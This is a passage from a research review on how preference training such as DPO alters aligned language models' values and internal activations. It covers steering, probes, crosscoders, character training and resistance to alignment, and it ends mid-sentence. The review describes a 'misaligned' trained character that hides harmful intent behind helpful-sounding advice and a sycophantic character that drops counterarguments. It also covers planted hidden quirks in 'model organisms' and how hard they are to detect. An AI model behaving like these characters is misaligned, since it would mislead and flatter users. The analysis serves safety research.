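G_i(x) is 1 if feature i is unusually frequent in the prompt and 0 otherwise. ρ_j is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature j is active. A negative A_ij means that when feature i is unusually frequent in the prompt, feature j is more common in rejected answers.

For each new prompt, the method takes the prompt's 32 most frequent features, adds up their rows of A, and picks the 16 answer features with the most negative totals. It then weakens those 16 features at every token where they are active.

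The table compares DPO with steering along a single fixed direction, which the researchers estimated from the same kind of preference pairs. MT-Bench consists of open-ended, two-turn questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Test | SFT only | Fixed direction | DSPA | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench | 3.91 | 4.32 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| | AlpacaEval | 17.5 | 16.9 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
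| Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench | 4.39 | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| | AlpacaEval | 21.1 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MT-Bench | 4.12 | 4.48 | 4.86 | 5.52 |
| | AlpacaEval | 13.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 | 24.6 |

On MT-Bench, DSPA nearly matched DPO for both Gemma models and gave about half of DPO's improvement for Qwen. The fixed direction gave most of DPO's improvement in the smallest model, a quarter in Qwen and none in Gemma-2-9B. Steering that adapts to the prompt can evidently reproduce more of DPO's effect than a fixed vector, which agrees with the FSRL result.

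The comparison with DPO somewhat favors steering. DPO lowered the AlpacaEval scores of both Gemma models, and Wedgwood and colleagues note that they tuned DPO only lightly. They also don't check whether DSPA and DPO lead a model to take the same positions, and two methods can earn the same rating from GPT-4o by changing a model's answers in different ways.

To see what the steering changes, the researchers took the 50 features that the method most favors weakening and the 50 it most favors strengthening. They had GPT-5 mini sort these, along with 50 random features, into four categories.

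| Category | Weakened | Strengthened | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content (topics and meaning) | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Discourse features include filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that style and conversational manner dominate the preferences. Unlike FSRL, their method made little use of formatting.

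But managing a conversation can involve more than style. The five features with the strongest case for weakening include one for first-person statements of personal views and another for illegal or clearly harmful activities. A model that stops giving personal views may have become neutral, which is a change of position. GPT-5 mini labeled the features without systematic human checks, so it is hard to say how often managing a conversation involves more than style.

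### Method, data or judge

The data probably explain much of the emphasis on style. Both studies used UltraFeedback, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in that dataset seldom take different positions. Even a perfect method for identifying what such pairs reward would mostly find differences in quality and manner. Bhatia and colleagues' pairs with opposite stances had a very different effect, so preference optimization doesn't always emphasize style.

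The methods make the imbalance larger. DSPA measures the share of tokens on which a feature is active, which favors features that occur throughout an answer. In a 200-token answer, a polite tone that shows up on 40 tokens counts for 0.2, while a "No" that settles the question counts for 0.005. The ranking behind the table also adds up each feature's effect over all kinds of prompts, so a feature that matters only for questions about immigration would have a small total. Consistent with this, DSPA raised Gemma-2-9B's MT-Bench score from 4.39 to 4.82 with only 250 pairs, which would be difficult if it had to learn a separate preference for every topic. FSRL has a different weakness, because its adapter could lower the loss in ways that ruined the text.

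The automated judges may well have inflated the scores, but they matter less for the choice of features. Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that such judges tend to favor length and style. Length alone can't explain DSPA's results, because its answers from the Gemma models were slightly shorter than the originals on AlpacaEval. The calculation of A doesn't use the judge's ratings, and Ferrao and colleagues also measured each feature group's effect on the loss without a judge. A judge's bias can still enter earlier, through the preference labels. A reward model labeled the version of UltraFeedback used in the FSRL study, and if that model scored neatly formatted answers more highly, the adapter would have learned to produce neat formatting.

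Computing A from Bhatia and colleagues' opposite-stance pairs would help distinguish between these explanations. If features for positions on abortion or immigration ranked highest, the emphasis on style would be due mainly to UltraFeedback. If features for polite openings and filler phrases still ranked highest, the way DSPA counts features would be the more likely cause.

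## Six preference methods applied to models that were already aligned

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used six preference methods to train each of three models that were already aligned: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. They compared the behavior and internal activations of the trained models with those of the starting models. Several of the steering studies began with base models instead.

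The paper calls these starting models "base", which is easy to misread because they were already aligned. The difference between "base" and "DPO" in its tables is therefore the effect of extra preference training. DPO made preference labels harder to read from the activations of two of the three models, but benchmark scores hardly changed. Neither result is much evidence about the models' values.

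### The methods and the training

Three of the methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, appeared in the stance experiments. The other three are:

- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss and has no reference model.
- **KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which needs no pairs, only single answers labeled good or bad.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and each gets credit for beating the group's average reward.

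All six methods used versions of UltraFeedback. The researchers froze the original weights and trained low-rank adapters of rank 16 on the attention layers for one pass through the data.

### Probing for the preferred answer

The first instrument is a linear probe that tries to tell which of two answers the dataset prefers:

1. The model reads a prompt with the chosen answer, and the researchers record the activations at the last token, x_c. They do the same with the rejected answer to get x_r.
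2. They subtract the two: Δx = x_c − x_r.
3. Each pair supplies two training examples, Δx with the label 1 and −Δx with the label 0. The probe therefore has to use the direction of the difference and can't rely on its size.
4. They train a probe at every layer on 10,000 pairs and report the layer with the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent.

For behavior, they used MT-Bench, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent and the average MT-Bench score.

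| Method | Llama: probe | Llama: MT-Bench | Qwen: probe | Qwen: MT-Bench | SmolLM: probe | SmolLM: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.4 | 6.33 | 89.0 | 7.35 | 76.6 | 4.84 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 6.45 | 84.7 | 7.39 | 76.7 | 4.70 |
| SimPO | 84.6 | 6.62 | 89.1 | 7.33 | 76.6 | 4.59 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 6.23 | 89.0 | 7.37 | 76.6 | 4.94 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 2.12 | 85.4 | 5.41 | 76.9 | 4.70 |
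| GRPO | 94.6 | 6.36 | 94.8 | 7.35 | 81.8 | 4.69 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 6.31 | 97.0 | 7.28 | 92.2 | 4.70 |

DPO lowered the probe's accuracy by about four points in Llama and Qwen and left it unchanged in SmolLM. Sinha and colleagues conclude that DPO and ORPO "degrade understanding of preferences". They blame losses that directly compare the probabilities of two answers, unlike "PPO-style" methods, in which they include SimPO. But pairwise comparison alone can't explain the drop under DPO, because SimPO also compares two fixed answers. SimPO used the same data and learning rate as DPO here, and its probe results stayed within 0.2 points of those of the starting models.

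The explanation for KTO's high accuracy has a similar problem. The paper attributes it to a setting that penalizes bad answers more heavily than it rewards good ones, but the appendix lists the same weight, 1.0, for both. The appendix says that the probe's pairs came from the "corresponding" version of UltraFeedback, so the probes for KTO and DPO may have been run on different texts. A difference in texts can't explain GRPO's gain, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and showed no gain.

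ORPO's collapse on Llama looks like damage to the model's general abilities. Llama's reasoning score fell from 6.30 to 3.10 and its coding score from 4.80 to 1.45. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which may have contributed, although SmolLM did about as well with ORPO at the same settings as it did with DPO.

### A readable label is not a value

The probe tests whether a model's activations after reading an answer contain a signal that tracks the dataset's label. A model can carry that signal and still write bad answers. In the ORPO version of Llama, which could barely hold a conversation, the probe identified the preferred answer 78.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as in the DPO version. In Qwen, the probe was slightly more accurate on the ORPO version than on the DPO version, even though the ORPO version scored two points lower on MT-Bench. The probe was most accurate after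 KTO in all three models, although their MT-Bench scores fell slightly.

The probe could also miss a reversal of values. Suppose every chosen answer opposes a ban on cars and every rejected one supports it. Before training, 60 percent of the model's answers support the ban, and afterwards 17 percent do. Both checkpoints easily distinguish arguments for the ban from arguments against it, so the probe scores close to 100 percent both times. Even if training flipped the sign of the internal signal, the score would be the same, because each checkpoint gets a new probe, which would learn the new sign.

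A fall in probe accuracy is also hard to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues found that most UltraFeedback pairs differ more in quality and manner than in stance, so accuracy might fall only because the model separates thorough answers from brief ones less cleanly. The probe also can't show that the model uses the signal, which Herrmann and Levinstein require.

### Following one feature through training

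The second instrument is a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model's activations. Sinha and colleagues found the feature with the highest average activation over a set of prompts, ignoring special tokens and positions that mostly reflect the chat template. They then ran each newly trained model's activations through the same autoencoder and measured this "anchor" feature's activation at the same positions.

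The anchor remained the most active feature on average in all three models after each of the six methods. ORPO weakened it markedly in Llama and Qwen, but DPO had no comparable effect. The paper reports a 400 percent drop in Qwen's median activation, which presumably means a fourfold reduction, since activation can't go below zero.

An anchor chosen mainly for being active is unlikely to represent a value. A related study of Qwen3-1.7B, *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026), found that the most heavily connected feature responded to numbers, whitespace and markup, and was active on most tokens. A model could reverse its view of immigration without any change in a feature like that.

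The autoencoders were small, and their published settings are inconsistent. The paper reports a dictionary of 4,096 features, but the anchors for Llama, Qwen and SmolLM are numbered 15,132, 6,910 and 10,154. It also reports 200,000 training tokens in batches of 2,048, or about 98 updates, which is fewer than the 100 planned for learning-rate warmup.

Some of the apparent differences between methods come from comparing different layers. By one measure, features were about four times as active in Llama after KTO and ORPO as in the starting model (159 and 170 against 40). But the starting model's figure comes from layer 11 and the other two from layers 24 and 25. In Qwen and SmolLM, where the KTO and starting-model figures come from the same layer, KTO barely changed the figure. It was 600 after KTO and 573 before in Qwen (layer 24), and 34.4 after and 33.5 before in SmolLM.

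### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

The third instrument, a crosscoder, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one list of features for both, but gives each feature two vectors: w₁, which helps rebuild the starting model's activations, and w₂, which does the same for the trained model. Two numbers then describe what happened to the feature:

ρ = ‖w₂‖ / ( ‖w₁‖ + ‖w₂‖ )

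θ = the angle between w₁ and w₂

When ρ is about 0.5, a small θ means training kept the feature, while a large θ means training rotated it, so the same feature now points in a new direction. A ρ of 0.33 means the second vector is half as long as the first, so the feature is weaker. A ρ near 1 suggests that only the trained model has the feature.

Sinha and colleagues report that all six methods preserved most of the starting model's features. DPO rotated more of the shared features, ORPO weakened many, and KTO added new ones while keeping most of the old. They argue that DPO's rotations made the preference labels harder to read. But rotating the whole activation space would not hurt a linear probe trained afterwards, because it would find the label in its new direction. The labels become harder to read only if training makes different features overlap or shrinks the useful ones relative to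 the rest, and the rotation angles alone don't show whether either happened.

The classification of features is questionable. Under the cutoffs listed for every DPO run, a feature counts as exclusive to the starting model if ρ is below 0.40 and as exclusive to the trained model if ρ is above 0.50. A feature whose vector grew by 2 percent would therefore count as new. In 17 of the 18 runs, the range for shared features has an upper limit below its lower limit, so the listed cutoffs may contain an error.

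By the end of training, only 3 to 6 percent of each crosscoder's features still activated. The researchers had forced 6 percent of the features to be shared between the two models, to keep the crosscoder from producing false differences. In most runs, fewer features than that remained active, so the design may have produced some of the sharing they found.

Crosscoders can also show differences that aren't there. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and finds that most of the "chat-only" features from a standard crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. A different way of enforcing sparsity largely fixed the problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests its method for this error by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and finds no spurious signal. Sinha and colleagues report no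 such control, so it is unclear how much rotation their crosscoders would show between two identical models.

### How much the training changed

DPO may have changed these models very little. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to another Qwen3-4B instruct model with the same learning rate and adapters of rank 32, using pairs of math solutions. DPO changed the weights about 13 times less than SFT, which used a learning rate ten times higher. The model scored 94.0 percent on grade-school math before training, 94.2 after DPO and 87.6 after SFT. DPO's main advantage was that it preserved the starting model's ability, although the paper's abstract presents it as the most accurate method.

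DPO's small update also spread over more directions than SFT's, with an effective rank of 24.5 against about 16. This doesn't fit well with D-STEER's single-direction account, although noise can also make a very small update look spread out.

A four-point drop in a probe's accuracy is too large to come from the choice of test pairs, since 10,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.4 points. But a second DPO run with a different random seed might produce a different drop, and Sinha and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the preference training. Chen, Le and colleagues measured this kind of variation. They linked features in a middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B to features in a later layer when both were active on the same text, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. They defined the distance between two models as the share of their combined links that appears in only one of them.

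| 29 training steps | Distance from the starting model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |

The SFT runs had clearly moved away from the starting model. The DPO runs were hardly further from it than from each other, and the distance was about the same at 12 and 60 steps. These adapters had the same rank as Sinha and colleagues' and made up 0.37 percent of the model's weights. But the training was much shorter and used examples of function calling, so the UltraFeedback runs may have moved further.

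The behavioral test, MT-Bench, is too small to detect modest effects, because each average covers only 80 judged turns. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average has a standard error of about 0.28, more than twice the 0.12 points that Llama gained from DPO. The test's categories, such as math, coding and roleplay, also don't measure stances or refusals. Llama could have become more willing to write malware, or less willing to criticize a user, with no effect on these scores.

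Some preference training on already-aligned models does change their scores. *SimPO* (2024) describes training Gemma-2-9B-it with DPO on pairs of its own answers. The model's scores rose from 51.1 to 67.8 on one benchmark and from 40.8 to 58.9 on another, while its scores on two other benchmarks changed by about a point or less.

### Similarity between whole models

Other researchers compare whole models, often to find out whether someone has secretly copied one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, tested several such "fingerprints" on descendants of Llama-2-7B, a base model. One of them compares hidden states with centered kernel alignment (CKA). Both models read the same questions, and for each model a table K records how similar its activations for question i are to those for question j, after subtracting the average activation. If K′ is the second model's table, then

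CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ K′_ij² )

The result is 1 if the two models arrange the questions in the same pattern, and the fingerprint is the average of this result over the layers. Another fingerprint measures how well a linear combination of the original model's output scores reproduces the descendant's scores, and 1 is again a perfect match.

| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Hidden states | Outputs |
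|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, trained with DPO | 0.926 | 0.674 |
| Another DPO-trained model | 0.950 | 0.714 |
| PPO-trained model | 0.746 | 0.989 |
| Vicuna 1.5, SFT only | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CodeLlama, 500 billion more training tokens | 0.995 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2-7B with 5 percent pruned at random | 0.637 | 0.992 |

The hidden states of the two DPO-trained models stayed close to Llama-2-7B's, but their outputs changed more. This is only weak evidence that DPO changes what a model writes and leaves its internal representations mostly intact, because hidden-state similarity doesn't reliably track how much a model has learned or how much its behavior has changed. CodeLlama's hidden states were even closer to the original's after training on 500 billion more tokens, and random pruning cut similarity to 0.64 but barely affected the outputs.

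PPO had the opposite effect to DPO, perhaps because PPO trains the model on its own answers. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) also finds that online reinforcement learning makes internal activations stronger and more varied, whereas DPO does not consistently do so compared with SFT.

CKA can miss the kind of change that the steering studies describe, because subtracting the average removes any vector that training adds to every question. If DPO only added one such vector at some layer, CKA at that layer would be exactly 1, even if the vector made the model refuse every request. CKA also averages over TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, so a new position on abortion or immigration might barely change the score.

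Because the fingerprints compare each descendant with a base model, they include the effect of any SFT that came before DPO. Chen, Le and colleagues avoided this by using Tülu 3, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. With the same kind of feature links, they found an overlap of 0.669 between the Llama-3.1-8B base model and the SFT version, and 0.796 between the SFT and DPO versions. The reinforcement learning that followed changed much less, with overlaps of 0.906 and 0.958 for two versions.

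By this measure, DPO moved the SFT model about three-fifths as far as SFT had moved the base model. There is only one checkpoint per stage, so it is unknown how much of that distance a repeated run would reproduce. Still, DPO moved the model several times as far as the short adapter runs did, so the small effects in those runs may not carry over to preference training as developers practice it. The links come from general text, however, and show only that features became active together in new combinations, not whether any of those features affect the positions the model takes.

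## Training a new character into an instruct model with preference pairs

Most UltraFeedback pairs differ little in the positions they take, so the six-method comparison was a weak test of whether preference training can change an aligned model's values. A stronger test uses pairs written to change the assistant's whole character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained the instruction-tuned ("instruct") releases of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B this way. Companies such as Anthropic use "character training" to shape their assistants' personalities but haven't published the full details.

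### Eleven characters and their constitutions

For each of 11 characters, the researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. Eight are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic characters. The other three are more directly about values. The "flourishing" character puts humanity's good first and tells hard truths, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harmful intentions behind advice that sounds helpful.

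The first of two training stages is mainly DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen answers after being given the constitution and instructed to embody it. The model being trained answers the same prompts without any constitution to produce the rejected answers. The prompts come from the LIMA dataset and about 500 new questions per character, such as whether to lend money to a sister who will probably waste it. Each character's data total about 6 million tokens.

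In the first stage, the researchers combined DPO with a KL penalty and an SFT term on the chosen answers, giving the SFT term a weight of 0.1. At the start of training, with β = 0.1, DPO raises the log-probability of a chosen answer with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The paper doesn't specify whether the SFT term is summed or averaged over the answer's tokens, so its effect could be stronger than DPO's if summed or negligible if averaged.

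The chosen answers all come from GLM, so training rewards GLM's other habits as well as the character. In the published examples, a few short paragraphs often replace Llama's long numbered lists, and this change could come from either the character or GLM's own style. Pairs with GLM answers written without a constitution would have separated the two.

In the second stage, called introspection, the model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 reflections in response to prompts such as a request for a biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then run SFT on these 12,000 texts. The constitution is in the prompt when the model writes the texts but not during training, so this stage partly teaches the constitution a second time.

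### The traits a model chooses to express

Asking a model to describe its personality is unreliable, so Maiya and colleagues had it choose between traits. A system prompt named two of 144 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt whichever it preferred without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 judgments, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, the same kind of rating used for chess players. When two traits are 200 points apart, the judge should pick the higher-rated one about 76 percent of the time.

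After both stages of training, the scores were much more spread out, so the models had stronger preferences. Models trained on the flourishing and loving characters both showed traits such as arrogance less often, but the flourishing models became more ethical and less sycophantic, while the loving models became gentler and more contemplative. Models trained on the misaligned character became more argumentative and less remorseful. The three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

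These changes go beyond the wording of the constitutions, which mostly describe the desired traits and not the opposing ones that became rarer. But a persistent style could produce nearly all of these changes. If a model always sounds gentle, it will appear to have chosen "gentle" whenever that trait is an option. The researchers call the traits "interaction styles", and most of them, such as "verbose", "formal" and "poetic", describe manner. "Ethical" is an exception, but the judge assesses only whether an answer seems ethical, not whether it recommends something different. The three models could also have converged partly because they imitated the same teacher, which was the judge as well.

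### Telling the model to drop the character

A second test checks whether the character persists when the model is told to drop it. The models answered 500 new prompts, each repeated with eight different instructions. One told the model not to role-play, another asked for a neutral tone, and a third asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A classifier trained on answers to the plain prompts then predicted which of the 11 characters had written each response.

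Models given a character only through a system prompt often reverted to a generic assistant. Steering vectors maintained the character much better in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained in only the first.

The comparison with system prompts is less informative than it looks, because a model that drops a prompted character when told to stop is following the newer of two instructions, while a trained character has no instruction to withdraw. Some of the eight instructions are also ambiguous for a trained model. If asked to respond in the way that feels most like itself, a model trained to be sarcastic could reasonably stay sarcastic. The classifier can also succeed by recognizing jokes, apologies or rhymes, so the test mainly shows that a manner of speaking persists.

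The researchers also had the original model write the first answer in a conversation, then asked the trained model to "tell me more". The generic first answer should make the trained model more likely to return to the old character. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the second answer, which is 1 for perfect identification and about 0.09 for guessing among 11 characters. It also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from other methods.

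| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer in character, first stage only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second answer in character, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Both stages more coherent than first stage only | 77% | 75% | 88% |
| Both stages more coherent than system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Both stages more coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The preference stage alone therefore kept most answers in character after a generic start, and the second stage helped considerably. Maiya and colleagues credit the introspective data for this gain. But the second stage also more than doubled the training and included long conversations, whereas the preference stage used only single answers. Extra SFT on ordinary in-character conversations might have worked as well.

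The steering results are weak evidence about whether a vector could reproduce DPO, because the researchers built their vectors from prompted answers to a single request, "please talk about anything", rather than from the changes DPO made. They also had to set the steering strength by hand for each model, at values between 0.7 and 525.

### Where the answers favor something different

Maiya and colleagues describe character training as changing "manner" over "content". In their opening example, a user asks where to buy steroids. Every version of the model declines, but one is sarcastic, one is gentle and one is poetic, which is a change of style by the definition used here.

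Other examples in the paper don't fit that description. The appendix includes Llama's answers before training, after the first stage and after both, which show some of the effect of the preference stage by itself. In one example, a user who has been arguing with a partner asks how to assert control in the relationship. The original model recommends respect and compromise. The misaligned model, after the first stage alone, recommends rules that ensure the user always gets their way and adds that the partner's feelings don't matter. The two models give conflicting advice, which a change of tone alone couldn't produce.

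The sycophantic model also changes its position. When a user plans an essay arguing that all music since the 20th century is objectively bad, the original Llama offers help and counterarguments. After the first stage of training, the sycophantic model calls the idea brilliant and offers no counterarguments. By contrast, when someone asks whether to call the police about a barking dog, the nonchalant model gives much the same advice as the original, in a more relaxed tone.

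These are single answers that the researchers selected, so they don't show how common such changes are. The capability tests provide more systematic evidence, though Maiya and colleagues ran them for a different purpose. All are multiple-choice tests scored by which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so the tone and length of the model's own writing can't affect the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after both stages for two of the three characters tested.

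| Model | Character | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge (science) | MMLU (knowledge) | WinoGrande (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Original | 45.9 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 72.6 |
| | Flourishing | 42.9 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| | Misaligned | 34.1 | 41.9 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen | Original | 54.7 | 59.0 | 74.1 | 59.5 |
| | Flourishing | 47.9 | 61.3 | 74.2 | 70.2 |
| | Misaligned | 35.6 | 52.7 | 73.5 | 67.2 |
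| Gemma | Original | 43.9 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 61.2 |
| | Flourishing | 44.5 | 57.3 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| | Misaligned | 35.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 | 61.8 |

Training in the misaligned character lowered TruthfulQA scores by 8 to 19 points. The character's constitution calls for plausible but misleading information, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. General damage to the models is unlikely to be the main cause, because WinoGrande scores fell only slightly in Llama and rose in the other two models. The strongest evidence comes from Qwen, which kept nearly all of its knowledge, as measured by MMLU, but became much more likely to favor a common falsehood on TruthfulQA.

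This is the study's best evidence of a change beyond style, since the models learned to mislead from free-form answers and then preferred false answers in a different format. But the flourishing character also lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score by about 7 points, so part of the 19-point fall may not be due to malice. The 7-point drop and a rise of more than 10 points on WinoGrande also contradict the paper's statement that only the misaligned character changed capabilities notably. There are no scores for the first stage alone, so the preference pairs may not have caused the whole effect.

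### Tests of choices

Other work on character training measures choices directly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores how often a model picks the option that is best for an agent with constant absolute risk aversion. Such an agent values an amount of money w at

u(w) = −exp(−a × w)

where a is its degree of risk aversion, set to 0.01. With amounts in dollars, an even chance of winning $200 or nothing is worth only about $57 to this agent, so it would rather have $60 for certain. Training made the models substantially more risk-averse. In the Gemma models, the preference also carried over strongly to gambles with computing time and more weakly to gambles with lives or with another user's money.

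A polite or cautious tone doesn't determine which gamble a model takes, so training must have changed which choices the answers favor. The uneven transfer suggests that the models learned something broader than a rule about money but narrower than a general aversion to risk. The Qwen models learned much less from training, even though a prompt could make all four models act in character. This means that success in bringing out a trait with a prompt doesn't reliably predict how well training will instill it.

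*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a similar change in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had rarely picked certain cheeses or American companies over the alternatives. After training on a constitution that favored them, it almost always picked them. On a test of harmful behavior by AI agents, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the original and the third did about the same. The training used reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence that an aligned model can acquire new preferences, but it doesn't show that DPO can instill them.

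### The same behavior, learned by different routes

The character studies measure behavior, while *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the way a model acquires a trait affects what researchers can find inside it. The team used several methods to teach models three harmless quirks: a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of war. Models with deliberately planted behaviors are called "model organisms", after the animals that biologists use to study disease.

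For half of the work, the researchers took Gemma 3 1B, a fully post-trained assistant, and added another DPO phase on OLMo 2's preference data. In the "integrated" version, pairs expressing the quirk made up less than 2.5 percent of that data. In the "post-hoc" versions, the model went through the added phase with ordinary data, then learned the quirk separately through DPO, SFT on example answers or SFT on documents. The researchers adjusted each run so that a given quirk would appear about equally often in all versions.

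On relevant questions, integrated DPO raised the rate of false baking claims from 2.8 to 30.8 percent, recommendations of Italian food from 2.8 to 13.6 percent, and submarine mentions from 15.2 to 77.5 percent. On unrelated questions, the rates were at most 0.3 percent. The submarine mentions are mostly a habit of bringing up a topic, but the food preference changes what the model recommends, so it is a very minor expressed value. DPO taught this preference to an already-trained assistant using a small fraction of the pairs.

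The researchers then tried to discover the quirks from the models' activations on unrelated prompts. Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They gave it the differences between each model's activations before and after the added DPO phase. Another language model, which wasn't given the quirk, used the descriptions to guess what training had changed.

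Across the Gemma and OLMo models, the guesses were right 41.1 percent of the time for trained models in general but only 10.8 percent for integrated DPO. The integrated versions also had the lowest or second-lowest scores when the researchers steered a model with the activation differences and looked for the quirk in its writing. Sparse autoencoders, which they tried only on Gemma, did little better. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 versions scored above the noise level, and by a small margin.

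Two models can thus behave alike while one of them appears, from its activations, to have barely changed. Failing to find a value in the activations is weak evidence that training didn't change it. A quirk trained separately may also stand out only because the training was narrow, even if the quirk doesn't go deep. One method's results also changed considerably when Szablewski and colleagues used a different reference checkpoint, comparing the models with a sibling that had gone through ordinary DPO instead of with their common ancestor.

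The experiment doesn't isolate what caused the difference. Integrated runs usually used hundreds of thousands of pairs and a low learning rate, while post-hoc runs often needed only a few hundred or a few thousand examples. The ranking of the other methods varied between quirks and between OLMo and Gemma. The models are also very small, at about a billion parameters each.

### The theory that models spring back

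A character might pass all of these tests and still disappear in the next round of training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this fragility is built into language models. They call it "elasticity", meaning that pretrained models resist being moved away from their original behavior and return to it quickly after they have been moved.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program. A text can be stored in about

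−Σ_t log₂ p(token t | earlier tokens)

bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. The theory then imagines one model of limited size compressing three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. Each dataset influences the model in proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues derive that when the third dataset grows, the change in how well the model compresses each of the other two is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

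change for alignment data ≈ k × change for pretraining data, where k = pretraining size / alignment size

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Since k can be very large, a little fine-tuning should damage alignment far more than it damages what the model learned in pretraining.

The theory doesn't describe real training very well. Developers train on the datasets one after another, so the most recent data can have an influence far out of proportion to its size. For example, the character-training pairs contain about 6 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions, which makes k about a million. If influence were proportional to size, the pairs would have had almost no effect on the models.

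The derivation also has a sign problem. Ji and colleagues define their normalized measure as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value means better compression. They prove that the measure rises as fine-tuning data are added, but they interpret the rise as worse compression. Reversing the definition wouldn't help, because the sign of the result would reverse too. The proof may still bear on the relative size of the two changes, but it doesn't show that alignment is what gets lost.

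### Experiments on undoing training

The experiments are more useful than the theory, although they start from pretrained models given SFT, not from finished assistants. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (forward) and the later one on the earlier one's answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca data, the loss between the first and third checkpoints was 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward. Some other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

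However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean less resistance, because the earlier checkpoints' answers may just have been easier to predict. Training a third, unrelated model on both sets of answers would have shown whether they were.

The second experiment tested how quickly models return to their earlier behavior. Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B first learned from 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, which were either favorable movie reviews or safe answers to users. They then learned from 100 to 2,000 unfavorable reviews or unsafe answers. Their scores fell quickly at first and then leveled off. Models that had seen more positive examples started higher, fell faster and ended lower. This effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

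Ji and colleagues interpret the quick fall as a return to pretrained behavior and the leveling off as resistance to going further. But the second round of training directly taught the opposite behavior, so one would expect a fall even without any pull from pretraining. It is also hard to explain why the models with more positive training ended up with lower scores than the others, since models returning to the same starting point should have ended up level. Perhaps the first round taught the models to tell good reviews from bad ones, which made the opposite preference easier to learn.

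Another experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, they saw the same pattern in reverse. Whatever a model learned last may be easy to overturn, in either direction.

In another variation, the second round used DPO, with negative reviews as the chosen texts and positive ones as the rejected texts, and it also undid the SFT quickly. The researchers present this as evidence that alignment is fragile. It is equally evidence that preference optimization can reverse a tendency in an SFT model's writing, at least for the sentiment of movie reviews.

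### Whether an easily undone change is shallow

In the ideal case, DPO can be undone exactly, whatever it has changed. If a second run starts from the result of the first and uses the opposite reward, the factors by which the two runs multiply each answer's probability cancel:

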